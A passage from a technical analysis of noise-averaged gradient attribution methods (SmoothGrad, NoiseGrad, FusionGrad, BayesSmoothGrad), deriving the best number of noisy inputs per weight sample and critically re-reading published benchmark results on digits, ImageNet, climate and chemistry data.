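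Independent pairs are the best use of a fixed number of maps, but they need new weights for every map. Let drawing a weight sample take time $t_W$ and computing a map take time $t_A$. With fresh input noise, a total time of $T$ pays for $M = T/(t_W + K t_A)$ weight samples, so the variance is

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(v_a + \frac{v_b+v_c}{K}\Big)\big(t_W + K t_A\big).$$

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on $K$: $v_a t_A K$, which grows with $K$, and $(v_b+v_c)\,t_W/K$, which shrinks. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the best number of inputs per weight sample:

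$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{t_W}{t_A}\cdot\frac{v_b+v_c}{v_a}}.$$

In the *NoiseGrad* timings, drawing a weight sample on the graphics card took about as long as computing seven gradient maps. If the variances are equal, $K^*$ is $\sqrt 7$, or about 2.6. For the same computing time, using ten inputs per weight sample would give a variance 40% higher than using three. With a slower base method, such as Integrated Gradients, drawing a weight sample takes about as long as computing one map, and a single input per weight sample is best.

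Batching can raise $K^*$, because all the noisy copies for one weight sample can pass through the network together. If this cut the time per map to a tenth, $K^*$ would rise to about 8, close to the ten used in FusionGrad. With dropout, drawing new weights takes almost no time, so every noisy copy should get its own dropout mask. A stored ensemble has a fixed number of networks. For five networks with unit variances, the variance of the averaged map is 0.22 with 10 noisy inputs per network and 0.202 with 100, and only training more networks can bring it below 0.20.

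The variances can be estimated from a small pilot run. The variance of the maps within each network estimates $v_b + v_c$. The variance of the networks' average maps estimates $v_a + (v_b+v_c)/K$, so subtracting the first estimate divided by $K$ gives an estimate of $v_a$.

### The FusionGrad benchmark

The main test in *NoiseGrad* uses 256 images of handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, and a ResNet-9 with 98.5% accuracy. The base method is the plain gradient, and the scores use absolute values. Localisation is measured by relevance rank accuracy, the share of the 256 highest-scoring pixels that fall inside a square mask around the digit. The mask covers 256 of the 1,024 pixels, so a random map would get 0.25.

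| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness correlation | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that FusionGrad is significantly better than either method alone. This holds for three of the four measures, but NoiseGrad's maps are slightly sparser than FusionGrad's.

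The size of the gains is more informative than their significance. Of the 256 top pixels, about 187 fall inside the mask for the plain gradient, 212 for SmoothGrad, 214 for NoiseGrad and 216 for FusionGrad. Almost all of the improvement comes from adding noise of some kind, and combining the two kinds adds about two pixels over NoiseGrad alone. The faithfulness scores differ little relative to their standard deviation across images (about 0.15). Stability improves much more. Max-sensitivity falls fivefold from the plain gradient to FusionGrad, although it also depends on the scale of the maps.

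FusionGrad averages 100 maps, while Bykov and colleagues consider 25 to 50 enough for NoiseGrad, but the extra maps are less of an advantage than the counts suggest. If halving the noise halves the typical deviation of a score, the variance of 0.11 falls to about 0.03, which is within the range of 0.02 to 0.04 for NoiseGrad at full noise with 25 to 50 samples.

Bykov and colleagues repeated the localisation test using AUC on six architectures trained on the same type of image. FusionGrad scored highest on four, and NoiseGrad scored highest on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The average AUC over the six networks was 0.934 for the plain gradient, 0.963 for SmoothGrad, 0.972 for NoiseGrad and 0.976 for FusionGrad.

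Combining helped more on ImageNet, where the test used 250 photographs and a pretrained ResNet-18:

| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness correlation | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.548 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.433 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.688 | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.231 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.685 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.295 |
| FusionGrad | 0.747 | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.213 |

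FusionGrad's lead of 0.06 in localisation is large, but the comparison may be unfair to SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's noise had a standard deviation of 0.4758, which is 10% of the full range of ImageNet pixel values after the usual normalisation and half the level at which the method usually did best. The network may also use the background of natural photographs, which makes localisation a weaker test on them. Every faithfulness score is close to zero.

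### Base methods that gain nothing from combining

The appendix repeats both tests with Integrated Gradients and with GradientSHAP, a related method that varies the baseline and adds Gaussian noise to the input. The table gives the localisation scores.

| Base method and images | No noise | Input noise | Weight noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, digits | 0.640 | 0.668 | 0.688 | 0.698 |
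| Integrated Gradients, ImageNet | 0.527 | 0.543 | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| GradientSHAP, digits | 0.452 | 0.423 | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| GradientSHAP, ImageNet | 0.577 | 0.478 | 0.591 | 0.569 |

Weight noise alone beat the combination in three of the four rows. On the digits, it also did slightly better on faithfulness and stability for both base methods, though the differences were not significant for Integrated Gradients. The combination produced slightly sparser maps.

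GradientSHAP already includes input noise, and adding more made its localisation worse on both sets of images. This is what one would expect if the extra noise is redundant. Integrated Gradients already averages over many inputs, and adding input noise raised its localisation by only 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for the plain gradient.

The ImageNet faithfulness scores for Integrated Gradients are unusable because they are almost certainly the digit scores. All four means and standard deviations match the digit results to four decimal places, and the means are about 0.35, while the other ImageNet faithfulness scores are between 0.01 and 0.04.

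### Later tests

In an independent comparison, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*) ran SmoothGrad and FusionGrad on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. They used the plain gradient as the base method first, then their own alternative, the soft pullback. In a ReLU network, a soft pullback is computed like a gradient, but it replaces each unit's on-off switch, in the backward pass only, with a smooth function such as $\Phi(z/\tau)$, where $z$ is the unit's total input and $\tau$ sets the amount of softening. It softens max-pooling in a similar way.

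The table shows five measures. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the output change a map predicts when the input is altered and the actual change. Focus measures how much of the attribution falls on photographs of the right class in a mosaic. Monotonicity correlation is another test of faithfulness.

| Measure | Gradient | + input noise | + both | Soft pullback | + input noise | + both |
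|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 83.3 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Focus | 0.634 | 0.640 | 0.634 | 0.746 | 0.713 | 0.691 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.241 | 0.331 | 0.344 | 0.389 | 0.326 | 0.306 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 0.275 | 0.364 | 0.357 | 0.420 | 0.352 | 0.350 |
| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.952 | 0.639 | 0.855 | 0.119 | 0.220 | 0.362 |

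With gradients, adding weight noise to input noise clearly improved infidelity. The differences in focus and the two correlations are small enough to be chance, given standard deviations of 0.12 for focus and 0.35 to 0.40 for the correlations. Stability got much worse, the opposite of the 2021 result. One possible reason is sampling error, since an average over only a few weight samples depends heavily on which ones are drawn, and adding more noisy inputs doesn't fix that. On two other architectures, SmoothGrad had the best monotonicity correlation of all the methods, including FusionGrad.

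With soft pullbacks, each additional source of noise made all five scores worse, although the last step barely changed monotonicity. There was little to gain because soft pullbacks already soften the ReLU switch. For a single ReLU unit, averaging over input noise multiplies the gradient by $\Phi(w\cdot x/(\sigma\|w\|))$, which is the same kind of factor, and Satkiewicz and colleagues motivate their method as an approximation to such a local average. Adding noise therefore repeats this smoothing and introduces sampling error.

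Their comparison leaves out NoiseGrad, so it can't show whether input noise adds anything to weight noise.

Input noise and weight noise both helped little in a test on climate data. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to recognise the decade of a simulated global temperature map. The team, which includes two of the people behind *NoiseGrad*, set the weight noise by the same 5% rule. They converted each measure to a skill score, where 0 is no better than a random attribution map and 1 is perfect. In the fully connected network, all the attribution methods scored between 0.85 and 0.93 for stability, and neither SmoothGrad nor NoiseGrad was significantly better than the plain gradient.

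Bommer and colleagues attribute this to the low signal-to-noise ratio of climate data. Another possibility is that the plain gradient was already stable, leaving little to improve. Overall, FusionGrad fell into the same group as the plain gradient, scoring low on faithfulness and high on whether the map changes when the weights or the class change. Noise on the inputs is meaningful here because they are continuous, but that alone did not make averaging useful.

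### Why BayesSmoothGrad did not gain

In the pyridine test, adding input noise to BayesGrad did not improve its score, which was 0.544 without the noise and 0.536 with it (BayesSmoothGrad). If the scores of the 30 networks are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.006, so the two methods may be equally good, but a gain of more than about 0.004 from input noise is unlikely. Adding weight samples to SmoothGrad improved its score by 0.022, with a standard error of 0.009.

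Adding noise to the atom vectors seems to have been harmless at the level Akita and colleagues used. If the noise had made the vectors meaningless, SmoothGrad should have done worse than the plain gradient, but it did slightly better.

Poorly matched noise levels are harder to rule out. Akita and colleagues give a noise level of 0.15 for SmoothGrad but none for the combination, and they don't report accuracy with both kinds of noise applied at once. The standard deviation across the 30 networks rose from 0.019 for BayesGrad to 0.028 for the combination. Too much total noise could have caused this increase, but so could using fewer weight samples, and the paper doesn't give the number used for the combination.

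The evidence best supports a simpler explanation, that input noise had little to remove. Input noise on its own barely changed the mean score or the spread across networks. Most of the variation came from the choice of training compounds, and weight samples reduce that variation but input noise doesn't. On the digits, by contrast, input noise alone moved 24 more of the top pixels into the mask.

Averaging magnitudes may also have contributed. FusionGrad's code averages signed gradients, so fluctuations cancel. BayesSmoothGrad averages magnitudes, so any variation that input noise causes within a network raises an atom's score, whether or not the atom matters. Repeating the pyridine test with signed averages would separate this effect from the others.
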